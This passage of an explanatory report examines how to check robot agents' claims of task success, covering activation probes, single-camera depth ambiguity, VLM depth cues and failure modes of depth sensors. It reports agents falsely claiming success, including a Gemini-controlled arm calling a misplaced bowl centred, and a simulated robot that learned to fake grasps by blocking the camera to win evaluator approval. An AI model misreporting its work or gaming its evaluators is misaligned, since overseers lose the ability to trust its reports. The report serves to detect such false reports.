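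On a real arm, the probe scored 0.78 overall for individual moments. It scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans without spilling any, which is worse than guessing. Each task had only 20 runs, so the scores for each task are rough. Spilled beans take up a small part of the image, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the spills barely change the activations.

A depth sensor might catch some failures that this probe misses, because the probe's only information about the scene comes from the robot's own cameras. If the gripper hides the cup from those cameras, the activations can at best contain a guess about where the cup is. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on PaliGemma, the general vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. It scored 0.88, against 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same comparison. Training on robot actions helped, but much of the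 signal was already present in PaliGemma's encoding of the images.

### Information that a model has but does not use

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to ask for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four robot models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly requested one in only 0.5% to 13.0%, even though linear probes could accurately identify the new object from the models' activations.

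Even if a probe shows that the agent's activations encode an empty shelf, the agent may have reported "success" without using that information. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the agent believed the shelf was empty and lied.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see how the robot's behavior changes. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a model's activations during one task, then wrote them over its activations when it was given a different scene and different instructions. With π0.5, the robot repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed at the old position, on the wrong block if one was there and otherwise on nothing.

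These activations clearly control the movement, at least in π0.5. The effect was much weaker in two other models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%), so a finding about one model may not apply to another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a finer test, which swaps activations between pairs of inputs to separate the object a model selects from the location it reaches for. That distinction would also be useful for reports, since a model can falsely report on(cup, shelf) because it picked out the wrong object or because it misjudged where the right one is.

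To test whether a report depends on a probed belief, researchers would have to change only the part of the activations that encodes on(cup, shelf) and see whether the report changes. The models in these experiments output movements, so the test would need an agent that also writes reports and whose activations researchers can access.

### Comparing the probe, the report and the measurement

Despite those limits, a probe can help explain why a report is wrong. Suppose a probe, the agent's report and a depth measurement each indicate whether the cup is on the shelf. The table shows the six ways they can disagree.

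| Probe | Report | Measurement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On shelf | On shelf | Not on shelf | The evidence was missing, or the model misread it |
| Not on shelf | On shelf | Not on shelf | The report did not follow from what the model had encoded |
| Not on shelf | On shelf | On shelf | The report was true by luck, or the probe is wrong |
| On shelf | Not on shelf | On shelf | The agent did not report a success that it had encoded |
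| Not on shelf | Not on shelf | On shelf | The agent missed its own success |
| On shelf | Not on shelf | Not on shelf | The probe is wrong, or is reading the plan instead of the scene |

If the probe and the report agree but the measurement contradicts them, it is reasonable to give the agent another sensor. If only the report disagrees with the measurement, it makes more sense to change how the agent ends its tasks, for example by requiring it to describe the final scene before it can declare success. Both fixes assume that the measurement is right, and if the checker returns "undetermined", we can't tell from the comparison whether the report was false.

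Lu and colleagues had probes and the simulator's true state but no reports, while Chen and colleagues had reports and the true state but no probes. For Codex, the fresh judge is a rough substitute for a probe, because it shows what the same model can tell from the same images. On that reading, 38 of the 47 analysed false claims belong in the second row of the table. However, a model may encode something in a fresh context that it did not encode in the middle of a long task. The fresh judge is still probably the best substitute available to anyone outside the companies that run these models, because outsiders can't read the activations.

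An imperfect probe would also make reports appear to contradict the model's beliefs more often than they do. Suppose 200 reports falsely claim that the cup is on the shelf, and in 190 of those cases the model had encoded the cup as being there. A probe that is right 90% of the time would wrongly read "not on shelf" in 19 of the 190 cases and correctly read it in 9 of the other 10. Of the 28 apparent contradictions, 19 would be probe errors.

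## Why can one camera not settle how far away things are?

A camera image records the direction of each visible point but not its distance. In the standard mathematical model of a camera, light travels in a straight line from the point through the centre of the lens to the sensor. A point that is a distance Z in front of the lens, and a distance X to the right of the camera's line of sight, appears at

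$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

pixels to the right of the centre of the image. The focal length f is one of the lens parameters that calibration supplies, and here its unit is pixels. A matching formula gives the vertical position.

If X and Z both double, x stays the same. The same happens for any other factor k, because k cancels:

$$\frac{f\,(kX)}{kZ} = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

If everything in a room were half the size and half as far from the lens, the picture would be identical. Film-makers used to rely on this when they filmed model ships in place of real ones.

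The ambiguity also applies to individual objects, which is a bigger problem for a robot. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a block 6 cm wide and one metre away spans 600 × 0.06 / 1.0 = 36 pixels. If a gripper is directly in front of the block, 0.8 m from the camera, with its fingers 4.8 cm apart, the gap between the fingers also spans 600 × 0.048 / 0.8 = 36 pixels. The fingers therefore appear to touch the block on both sides, even though the block is 20 cm behind them.

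The robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, so the agent may well know that the gripper is 0.8 m away. But the outline in the image fits a 4.8 cm block in the gripper just as well as a 6 cm block behind the gripper. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because at four times the resolution both blocks would be 144 pixels wide.

### Grasps that only looked like grasps

OpenAI and DeepMind ran into this problem while training a simulated robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method, which lets people teach a behaviour without writing a formula for it. The robot starts by moving at random. Periodically, a person watches two short clips and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour) to these choices, then uses trial and error to find behaviour that scores higher. It then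 shows the person new pairs of clips, favouring those where its prediction of the better clip is least certain. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved what looked like a grasp, so the reward function gave this behaviour a high score and further training reinforced it. The robot didn't need any notion of deceiving people. Seen from that camera, a false grasp got about as much approval as a real one and was presumably easier to perform.

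The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. But the evaluators were still guessing from a flat picture, and a camera at the side would have shown the gap directly. The post gives no figures for how often the false grasps occurred or how well the lines worked.

In *World Action Agent*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, control a simulated arm using an overall view and two close-ups. The close-ups show the gripper from horizontal directions at right angles to each other, so an error along one line of sight appears as a sideways offset in the other picture. In one example, a bowl looked aligned with its target in the first close-up, but the second showed an offset, which the agent corrected. A side view helps only if the agent reads it correctly.

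Zhang and colleagues also inspected three failures from a set of 200 episodes. In one, the agent had to pick up a pudding box. It judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box, so it closed the gripper, although the side view had shown the box offset from the fingers. The gripper closed on nothing. The agent noticed this in the next image but used up the rest of its budget on similar attempts.

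In another episode, the agent had to put a bowl on a plate. It described the bowl as centred and supported, then let go. The bowl was off towards the edge of the plate, but the agent continued to describe the placement as centred and complete. (The third failure had little to do with distance. The agent lost track of which bowl it was supposed to move.)

Three episodes are too few to show how common these errors are, but the agent made them even with a side view among its images. A program that calculated the distance between the centres of the bowl and the plate would not have depended on the VLM's reading of a picture.

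*World Action Agent* draws its close-ups from a point cloud instead of taking them with two physical cameras, and it chooses the angles that best show the gripper and the object. These views are only as accurate as the depth data behind them. A "side view" drawn from a single photograph and a guessed depth map would look convincing but would contain no new evidence.

### Unknown lenses and unknown lighting

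So far, the focal length has been known. If it is unknown, an object at a different distance can produce nearly the same picture. A 6 cm block two metres away also spans 36 pixels if the focal length is 1,200 pixels instead of 600. The two pictures would differ slightly because the near parts of an object look larger relative to the far parts when the camera is close. That difference is easy to miss when the object's exact shape is also unknown. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes this ambiguity in pictures of faces, where a change in focal length can compensate for a change in distance.

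Robots normally carry calibrated cameras, but the calibration data doesn't always reach the model that interprets the images. Software also often resizes images before passing them to a VLM. Shrinking an image to half its width halves its focal length in pixels, and enlarging a cropped part has the same effect as zooming in. A model that receives only the image therefore has to estimate the focal length as well as the geometry of the scene.

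Shading might seem to offer a way out, since the pattern of light on a bowl shows that it curves. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1997), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that this evidence has a limit. The name comes from the shallow carvings on coins and temple walls, which look fully rounded from the front. Let z(x, y) be the depth of a surface at each point of the image. Then any surface of the form

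$$z'(x,y) = \lambda\, z(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y$$

can produce exactly the same picture, where λ (which can't be zero) flattens or stretches the surface along the line of sight, and μ and ν tilt it. To keep the picture the same, the light has to come from a different direction and the surface's own pattern of light and dark has to change too. Even the shadows match.

The proof assumes a matte surface, distant lights, and a camera far enough away that perspective is negligible. Under these conditions, more photographs from the same place don't settle the shape, even under different lighting, if the positions of the lights and the colouring of the surface are unknown. If the brightness of the surface and the strength of the light are known, only two shapes remain possible, mirror images of each other in depth, and cast shadows can show which is right.

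Moving the camera slightly doesn't help much either. In one example, a normal head turned by 5 degrees looks almost the same as a flattened head turned by 7 degrees, or a stretched one turned by 3.5. No one can work out the head's true depth from the pictures without knowing how far it turned.

To a single camera, a shallow tray can look like a deep dish, which matters if the agent reports that a spoon is inside a container. This ambiguity is worst when there is no perspective, and a robot's cameras are usually close enough for perspective to be noticeable. Belhumeur and colleagues point out that two views with perspective can be enough to determine an object's shape, but that the result is very sensitive to noise if the views are close together.

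### How a model estimates depth from one picture

A monocular depth model takes one ordinary image and outputs a depth map. Infinitely many depth maps fit the same image, but most are unlikely. A doll's-house kitchen can produce the same image as a real one, yet nearly every photograph of a kitchen shows a real one. A model can learn such regularities from examples and output the depths typical of similar pictures. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) reports that the latest general-purpose models draw on tens of millions of images.

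Many of these models estimate only relative depth, meaning the shape of the scene without its scale. They can show that a cup is nearer than the wall behind it, but not whether the gap is 20 cm or two metres. Metric depth models estimate distances in metres, so they have to account for the unknown lens as well as the unknown scale, and some convert every image to what a standard camera would have seen. According to *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025), their precision "remains limited compared to measurement technologies". A 5% error would misplace a cup one metre away by 5 cm.

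Whether an error in scale matters depends on the test. If the depth map makes everything 5% too distant, a cup that touches the shelf in the room still touches it in the map, so a test of contact can still give the right result. But if the checker takes the shelf's position from a stored plan of the room and the cup's position from the depth map, the cup may appear to hover in front of the shelf or sink into it.

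An error in the distance between the cup and the shelf is more worrying. In ordinary photographs, cups nearly always rest on something. A model that has learned this might place a cup on the shelf when a gripper is holding it just in front of the shelf. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test with a cup, a shelf and a tape measure.

*Depth Anything with Any Prior* describes a method that combines accurate but incomplete sensor readings with a model's estimate of shape to fill in the gaps. The resulting map has a distance at every pixel, including those where the sensor measured nothing. This is useful for planning a movement, but a checker should record which pixels came from the sensor, or it may confirm a report using the model's estimate instead of a measurement.

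### The cues behind the estimate

Two cues can give an actual distance by simple arithmetic. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, set out both. The first uses the size of a familiar object. If its real height is H and it is h pixels tall in the image, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

The second uses the point where the object meets the ground. If the camera is a height Y above flat ground, and the object's base appears at y, below the horizon at $y_h$, then

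$$Z = \frac{fY}{y - y_h}$$

To find out which cue depth networks rely on, van Dijk and de Croon tested four that were designed for driving. They cut cars out of street photographs and pasted them into empty spaces in others, as if the cars were up to three times as far away. When they changed both the car's size and its position in the image, three networks estimated the distance about right and the fourth overestimated it. When they changed only the position, all four were still roughly right. When they changed only the size, none of the estimates changed, even for a car a third as wide as the original.

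The ground rule depends on the camera's tilt, which the networks only partly took into account. When the true horizon moved in the images, the horizon implied by the depth map of one network, MonoDepth, moved only 60% as far. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a camera one metre above the ground, an object whose base is 300 pixels below the horizon is two metres away. One degree of tilt moves the horizon by about 10 pixels, so a network that didn't correct for tilt would misjudge the object's distance by about 7 cm.

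MonoDepth could also miss objects altogether. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, the depth map showed flat road where the objects stood. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the network needed a strong edge where an object met the ground. For a checker, a missed object could be worse than a wrong distance, because the map would show empty space with no sign of an error.

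These networks are old. Mortimer (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the tests on a newer one, DPT, which did much better on several of them. But even a network that applied the ground rule perfectly would often misjudge distances in a home, because so many household objects are not on the floor. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the floor is looking at a cup one metre away on a shelf 0.9 m high. The base of the cup is 0.6 m below the camera, so it appears 360 pixels below the horizon. The rule treats the cup as standing on the floor and gives a distance of 600 × 1.5 / 360 = 2.5 m.

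### Vision-language models and misleading cues

VLMs can make a similar mistake. They don't usually output a depth map, but an agent that looks at a picture and reports that the cup is in the gripper has judged depth. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, examined how VLMs make such judgements. In most photographs, objects higher in the image are farther away. Min and colleagues separated questions where this rule gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one.

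Every model in the comparison did worse when the rule was wrong. On EmbSpatial-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the large model Qwen3-VL-235B was right 73.3% of the time when the rule worked and 41.7% when it didn't. On a second benchmark, the gap was much smaller, at 98.1% against 90.8%. Questions that fit the rule outnumbered the others by more than seven to one in EmbSpatial-Bench, so a model could get a good overall score while doing badly on the exceptions.

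Training on more spatial data didn't reliably fix this. When Min and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen2.5-VL two million extra examples, its accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench rose from 54.7% to 60.9% where the rule worked, but fell from 32.6% to 24.0% where it didn't. They also built artificial scenes inside a tunnel, where objects can be attached to the floor, walls or ceiling, so they could move an object up or down in the picture without changing its distance. The models still did better when the farther object was higher.

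In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested apparent size as well as vertical position by asking eleven VLMs which of two objects was closer to the camera. They used computer-generated scenes, where they could set distance, size and vertical position separately, and real photographs with depth readings from a sensor. From the photographs, they picked pairs of objects for which a cue was misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, where guessing would score 50%.

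| Model and images | Both cues right | Size misleading | Vertical position misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, generated | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, generated | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, photographs | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, generated | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, photographs | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

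The drop is smaller in photographs, where the conflicts are less extreme. The cues are also usually correct, at least for vertical position. In the photographs, before any selection, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in position, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

Some of these errors occur even when the model's activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. Zou and Marttinen trained a linear probe to read which object was closer from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations. On the generated scenes with misleading vertical positions, the probe was right 99.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 42.8% of the time. The images presumably still contained other cues, such as shadows, which the model encoded but gave too little weight in its answers.

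Shifting the activations for the two objects in opposite directions, according to which one the probe indicated was closer, strengthened this signal and raised accuracy on those scenes to 71.4%. The same method helped some models much less and made Gemma-4-31B worse on photographs, so it isn't a general fix.

Both papers tested models that anyone can download, and the agents built on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may be better at judging depth. But even a model that reads depth cues better has to guess when a picture fits two arrangements equally well, and a robot that often puts its hand between the camera and the object will take many such pictures.

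### What settles the distance

One camera can measure the distance to an object of known size, using the first of the two formulas above. If the checker has the block's true width of 6 cm on file, an image width of 36 pixels puts the block at 600 × 0.06 / 36 = 1.0 m, so it can't be in a gripper 0.8 m away. An error of one pixel in the width changes the answer by about 3 cm. A wrong width on file can cause a much larger error. If someone swaps the block for a 4.8 cm one that really is in the gripper, the checker will still place it a metre away and contradict a true report. A printed marker of known width, stuck to the object, makes this mistake less likely.

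A second viewpoint works for objects of any size. Move the camera a distance b to the right, without turning it, and each point shifts to the left in the image. The size of the shift, d, is the difference between the two positions:

$$d = \frac{fX}{Z} - \frac{f(X-b)}{Z} = \frac{fb}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z = \frac{fb}{d}$$

The shift between the two pictures doesn't depend on the object's width. When the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the block one metre away shifts by 60 pixels and the gripper at 0.8 m shifts by 75, so the two, which were aligned in the first picture, are 15 pixels apart in the second. A camera one metre away at the side would show the separation more clearly, because the 20 cm gap would span 120 pixels.

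The camera has to move far enough. If it moves 1 cm, the block shifts by only 6 pixels, and misjudging this by one pixel would put the block anywhere from 86 cm to 1.2 m away. The direction also matters. If the camera moves 10 cm straight towards the block, each edge of the block moves outwards from 18 pixels to 20, and each finger from 18 to 20.6. That leaves about half a pixel to distinguish a grasp from a 20 cm gap, so lowering the camera straight towards an object is a poor way to check for a grasp.

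Calculating depth also requires knowing b, the distance the camera moved. If the camera moved twice as far and the whole scene were twice as large and twice as distant, the shifts would be the same. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states more generally that, with calibrated cameras, the only remaining ambiguity is a scale factor that applies to both the scene and the camera's movement.

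A robot arm can supply the distance between two camera positions, because its joint angles give the position of a camera on its wrist. Saxena, Driemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *Robotic Grasping of Novel Objects*, did this with a cheap webcam. The arm moved it to two or more positions, a program marked likely places to grip in each picture, and the robot reached for the point where the lines of sight crossed. The robot grasped 87.5% of objects of kinds it hadn't trained on, with an average error of 1.85 cm in locating the grip.

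The arm was accurate to about a millimetre, but when Saxena and colleagues treated the camera positions as exact, the average error grew to 15.4 cm. The program often marked several places in each picture, so a slight misalignment could probably make the wrong pair of lines appear to cross. A checker that uses this method should allow for small errors in the camera's position, even if the arm is specified as highly accurate.

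Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MG-Grasp*, combine known camera positions with a modern depth model. They photograph the scene from several positions, and a model that compares pairs of images estimates a depth map for each view, correct in shape but not in scale. The system finds points that appear in more than one picture and calculates their true distances from the camera positions, as in the example above. It then works out a scale factor for each view:

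$$s = \frac{\text{sum of the calculated distances}}{\text{sum of the model's distances for the same points}}$$

Suppose the model gives two points depths of 1.5 and 2.0 in arbitrary units, and their calculated distances are 0.6 m and 0.8 m. The scale factor is the sum of the distances divided by the sum of the depths, 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.4, and multiplying the whole map by 0.4 converts it to metres. A single scale factor can't correct a map whose shape is wrong, so a further step adjusts the depths until the views are consistent.

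Wang and colleagues measured how much the scale step contributed, using a standard score for predicted grasps with a maximum of 100. The full system scored 47.7 on images from one of the two cameras in the test set. When they instead estimated the camera positions from the pictures and matched that path to the real one, the score fell to 32.9. Without any correction for scale, almost none of the grasps were valid. The best system with a depth sensor scored 56.0.

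On a real arm, *MG-Grasp* used four pictures per scene from preset positions and succeeded in 35 of 40 grasps. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues' VLM-controlled arm succeeded in 71.1% of episodes with point clouds from depth cameras and 68.9% with point clouds reconstructed from eight colour images. These results suggest that several ordinary pictures can come close to a depth sensor, although they measure how well robots complete tasks rather than how well a checker detects false reports.

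A moving camera gives a wrong distance if something in the scene moves between pictures, such as a cup rolling away. The check is also not fully independent, because the camera's positions come from the arm's own joints, which guided the action being checked. And the program has to find the same point in both pictures. Wang and colleagues' remaining failures came partly from unreliable matches on shiny and nearly spherical objects. Their system discards matches with low confidence, and a checker could do the same and return "undetermined" when too few are left.

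## What do depth sensors measure, and when are they wrong?

Depth sensors calculate distance from other measurements. Some measure how far a point shifts between two viewpoints, and others measure how long light takes to reach a surface and come back. The calculation assumes that the light took the expected path. When it didn't, the sensor may return nothing for a pixel, or a wrong distance that looks the same as a correct one.

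A wrong distance can make the checker confirm a false report or contradict a true one, but a missing distance does little harm if the checker returns "undetermined".

### Stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance B apart, called the baseline. It takes both pictures at the same moment, so a rolling cup doesn't spoil the measurement as it would with a single moving camera. For each small patch of the left picture, a program searches along the same row of the right picture for the best match. The shift between the two patches is the disparity, d, and it gives the distance by the same formula as for a camera that moves sideways, $Z = fB/d$. If the program misjudges the disparity by a small amount Δd, the distance is wrong by about

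$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\Delta d}{fB}$$

A stereo camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, a baseline of 5 cm and a matching error of 0.1 pixel has a distance error of about 0.8 mm at half a metre, 3 mm at one metre and 28 mm at three metres. The error grows quickly because the disparity shrinks, from 64 pixels at half a metre to fewer than 11 at three. At three metres, the camera could hardly distinguish a cup at the front of a shelf from one that a gripper is holding 2 cm in front of the shelf.

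A wider baseline reduces the error but increases the minimum distance the camera can measure, because matching programs usually search only up to a maximum disparity. With a limit of 64 pixels, the camera in this example can't correctly measure anything closer than 50 cm. Doubling the baseline would increase that distance to a metre.

The formula also gives the right depth only if the program has matched the right patches. On a blank white shelf, every patch looks like its neighbours, so no match is clearly better than the others. *Learning Grasp Strategies with Partial Shape Information* (Saxena, Wong and Ng, 2008) points out that standard stereo returns no depth for the parts of an object without texture. Many robot cameras now project infrared dots onto the scene to give blank surfaces texture, a method called active stereo.

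Repeating patterns are more dangerous than blank surfaces because a wrong match looks almost as good as the right one, so a test of match quality may not reject it. Suppose the wall behind the shelf is one metre from the camera and has vertical slats 2 cm apart. The slats repeat every 12.8 pixels, and the true disparity is 32 pixels. If the program matches a slat with its neighbour, the disparity becomes 44.8 or 19.2 pixels, and the wall appears to be 71 cm or 1.67 m away.

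### Structured light

A structured-light sensor replaces one of the two cameras with a projector. The projector casts a known pattern, usually in infrared, and a program finds where each part of the pattern appears in the camera's picture. Each part leaves the projector in a known direction, so the program can calculate distances with the stereo formula, where B is now the gap between projector and camera. Microsoft's first Kinect worked this way.

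The projected infrared pattern solves the problem of blank surfaces, but only if the camera sees it clearly and the light travels straight from the projector to the surface. Sunlight also contains infrared and can wash the pattern out. A second projector can add dots that the program matches wrongly. A black surface absorbs most of the light, and a polished tray reflects it in another direction, perhaps onto another object.

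A nearby object also blocks the projector's light from a strip of background that the camera can see, leaving a gap in the depth data. If the projector is 5 cm from the camera, and a cup is 80 cm away in front of a wall at 1 m, the strip on the wall is 1.25 cm wide. Stereo cameras have a similar gap where only one lens can see the wall. The gap is always right beside the object, where a checker may need to look for a gripper finger.

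### Time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. If the delay is τ and the speed of light is c, the distance r is cτ/2, since the light travels out and back. Measuring distance to the nearest centimetre requires timing the light to within 67 trillionths of a second.

Horaud, Hansard and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies*, describe two ways of doing this. Pulsed sensors send a short flash and time its return, using detectors that can register a single photon. Continuous-wave sensors shine a light whose brightness rises and falls at a steady frequency, $f_{mod}$, and measure how far the returning light lags behind the outgoing light. This lag is the phase, φ. Each pixel compares the returning light with the outgoing signal at four evenly spaced points in the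 cycle. If the results are $C_0$ to $C_3$, then

$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{C_3 - C_1}{C_0 - C_2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{c\,\varphi}{4\pi f_{mod}}$$

The camera can also use the same four numbers to calculate the strength of the returning signal and the amount of background light, so it can discard pixels where too little of its own light came back.

The distance r runs along the line of sight, whereas Z in the stereo formula is the distance straight ahead. If a point is 30 degrees to one side and r is 1 m, Z is about 87 cm. Software has to convert between the two before it can compare readings from different types of sensor.

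A continuous-wave camera can also confuse distances that are a whole number of cycles apart. The phase starts again from zero after each full cycle, so the camera can only measure distances unambiguously up to

$$r_{max} = \frac{c}{2f_{mod}}$$

A time-of-flight camera that measures phase at a modulation frequency of 100 MHz has an unambiguous range of 1.5 m, so it reads a surface at 2.0 m as 0.5 m. A lower frequency extends the range, but the same phase error then causes a larger distance error.

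Most cameras resolve this ambiguity by measuring at a second frequency. At 100 MHz, a reading of 0.5 m could mean 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 or 5.0 m. At 80 MHz, the range is 1.875 m, so the camera reads 0.125 m for the same surface, which could mean 0.125, 2.0, 3.875 or 5.75 m. Only 2.0 m is in both lists. The next match is at 9.5 m, so the combined range is 7.5 m. The Kinect v2 uses several frequencies between 10 and 130 MHz, and Horaud and colleagues cite an accuracy of 0.5% between 0.8 and 4.2 m.

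The choice of frequencies trades range against tolerance for error. With 100 and 80 MHz, the closest wrong pair in the lists (3.5 and 3.875 m) is 37.5 cm apart, so ordinary errors won't make it look like a match. With 100 and 90 MHz, the combined range doubles to 15 m, but the closest wrong pair is only about 17 cm apart. *Frequency Domain TOF* (2015) warns that this method is sensitive to noise. *Depth Fields* (2015) demonstrates on simulated data that geometry from other viewpoints can also settle which distance is right.

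A second frequency helps much less with errors from light that arrives by several paths. Suppose a cup is one metre from the camera, next to a white wall. Most of the light goes straight to the cup and back, but some bounces off the wall first. Suppose this light travels 40 cm farther and is a fifth as strong. The two signals add up to a single wave with a slightly later phase, so the cup appears 3.1 cm too far away at 100 MHz and 3.2 cm too far away at 80 MHz, a difference of only about a millimetre.

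Pulsed sensors have the same problem when the extra path is short. An extra 40 cm delays the light by 1.3 nanoseconds, but a typical pulse lasts several nanoseconds, so the two returns overlap.

Continuous-wave cameras also need time to collect light, often over hundreds of thousands of cycles. An object that moves during this time blurs, which is another reason to let a rocking cup settle before checking it.

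### Lidar

Lidar covers any method of measuring distance with laser light, including the pulsed cameras above. On robots, it usually means a scanner that sweeps one or more narrow beams across the scene and times each pulse. The pulses are far brighter than the background light, so lidar works outdoors and over long distances. According to Horaud and colleagues, it can measure many materials but not highly specular (mirror-like) ones.

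Scanners built for vehicles are a poor choice for checking a cup on a shelf. The 32-beam Velodyne scanner in the survey has beams 1.33 degrees apart vertically, or 4.6 cm at two metres, so only two or three would hit a cup 12 cm tall. In tests, the 64-beam model had noise of 3.0 to 3.5 cm, twice the manufacturer's figure. Such a scanner can confirm that the robot is at the right shelf, but checking the cup requires a smaller sensor, such as Intel's L515, a lidar camera that sweeps its laser over a small area to produce a full depth map.

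### Surfaces and lighting that cause errors

The same condition can cause a missing reading in one pixel and a wrong reading in the next.

| Condition | Why a reading may be missing | Why a reading may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | The glass reflects light away from the sensor | Light passes through, and the sensor measures what is behind |
| Mirror | The reflected light never returns | The sensor measures a reflected object and places it behind the mirror |
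| Black or steeply angled surface | Too little light returns | Stray light from elsewhere outweighs the weak signal |
| Polished metal | The light bounces away | Light arrives by way of another object, or a stereo program matches a highlight |
| Edge of an object | Only one viewpoint sees the background | One pixel combines light from the object and the background |
| Sunlight | It overwhelms the sensor's own light | It adds noise to the distance |
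| Another depth sensor | The two signals become unreadable | The sensor matches or times the other sensor's light |

A mirror can produce a convincing error. If a mirror is one metre from the sensor and a cup is half a metre in front of the mirror, the sensor may place a cup 1.5 m away, inside the solid wall behind the mirror. The measured distances to the parts of the reflected cup are consistent with each other, so its shape looks right.

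Errors at edges are smaller but much more common. When a pixel of a time-of-flight camera covers both the rim of a cup and the wall behind it, the depth reading usually falls somewhere between the two. The resulting points, called flying pixels, appear where there is no surface. If a gripper finger is just behind the cup, flying pixels can fill the gap and make the finger and cup appear to touch.

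Depth images are more likely to have holes where objects are dark. The time-of-flight camera that Saxena, Wong and Ng used was typically accurate to about 2 cm, but it tended to return no depth reading for dark objects or for surfaces at a steep angle.

Light from a second camera added as a check could interfere with the robot's own camera. Manufacturers can prevent this by giving each camera its own modulation frequency. Up to six SR4000 cameras, a model covered in the survey by Horaud and colleagues, can share a scene this way.

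### Measurements on transparent objects

Glass is a useful test because it often causes both kinds of error on the same object. *TransGraspNet* (2026), a paper about a system for handling laboratory glassware, attributes the errors to infrared light passing through the glass and to mirror-like reflections from its surface.

*MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. It used 23,524 test images of transparent objects, about half from an active stereo camera (Intel's D435) and half from the L515. The sensors returned no distance for 19.1% of the pixels on the objects. The distances they did return were wrong by 32 mm on average.

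A checker that ignored missing pixels would therefore keep about four fifths of the readings on a glass, many of them seriously wrong. An average error of 32 mm could easily make a glass on a shelf appear in the wrong place. Many of the wrong readings are distances to whatever is behind the glass, so a checker could contradict a true report because it measured the wall.

Measuring such errors requires a reliable reference, which a depth sensor can't provide by scanning the glass itself. In *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025), researchers photographed ten transparent objects, then replaced each with an opaque object of the same shape in the same position and measured the replacement. Compared with this reference, their method for estimating depth from images had an average error of about 2.3 cm for objects standing on a table.

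### Filling in missing depth

Depth completion fills the holes in a depth map with estimates, as *Depth Anything with Any Prior* does. It can make grasping more reliable, but it replaces an obvious gap with a value that may be wrong.

The simplest methods keep every distance the sensor returned and use those distances to fill in the missing pixels. This works badly on glass, where the neighbouring readings may belong to the background. Fu and colleagues tested two methods designed for opaque scenes, and these filled only 43% and 48% of the missing pixels to within 20 mm of the true distance. One of them barely changed the existing wrong readings.

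The MIR-Depth method allows for errors in the sensor's readings. It starts from an estimate based on the colour image, the sensor data and an outline of the object, then tests other possible distances over a wide and a narrow range. It filled 92.3% of the missing pixels with depths accurate to within 20 mm and reduced the average error of the existing readings from 32.1 to 5.6 mm.

These are good results, but about one filled pixel in 13 was still off by more than 20 mm. The model was also trained on images from the same collection as the test images. On four other collections, without further training, its average error on transparent objects ranged from 33 to 122 mm. A completed depth map of an unfamiliar kitchen could therefore be much less accurate, even if it looked just as tidy.

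Fu and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that training can't remove. If a fully transparent object is in front of a plain background, a single image may show almost no trace of its edges, so even a person couldn't determine its exact shape.

Some methods rely even more heavily on learned expectations. *SeeClear* (2026) generates an opaque version of a transparent object in the image, then estimates depth from the altered image. On real images, it had a lower error than three specialised methods, whose root-mean-square errors ranged from 25 to 40 mm. But its depth estimates come from a surface that a model generated, so they can't provide independent evidence of where the glass is.

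A completion model can indicate which of its distances are doubtful. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Depth*, start with a depth estimate from the colour image and scale it to fit the sensor's readings. They keep the sensor's distance wherever there is one and use the estimate in the holes. Each pixel with a reading gets a starting uncertainty of

$$U = \frac{|\,\text{estimate} - \text{sensor reading}\,|}{\text{estimate}}$$

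and each hole gets an uncertainty of 1. If the estimate puts a glass at 1.0 m and the sensor reads 1.2 m, the uncertainty is 0.2. A network then revises the distances and uncertainties together over five rounds.

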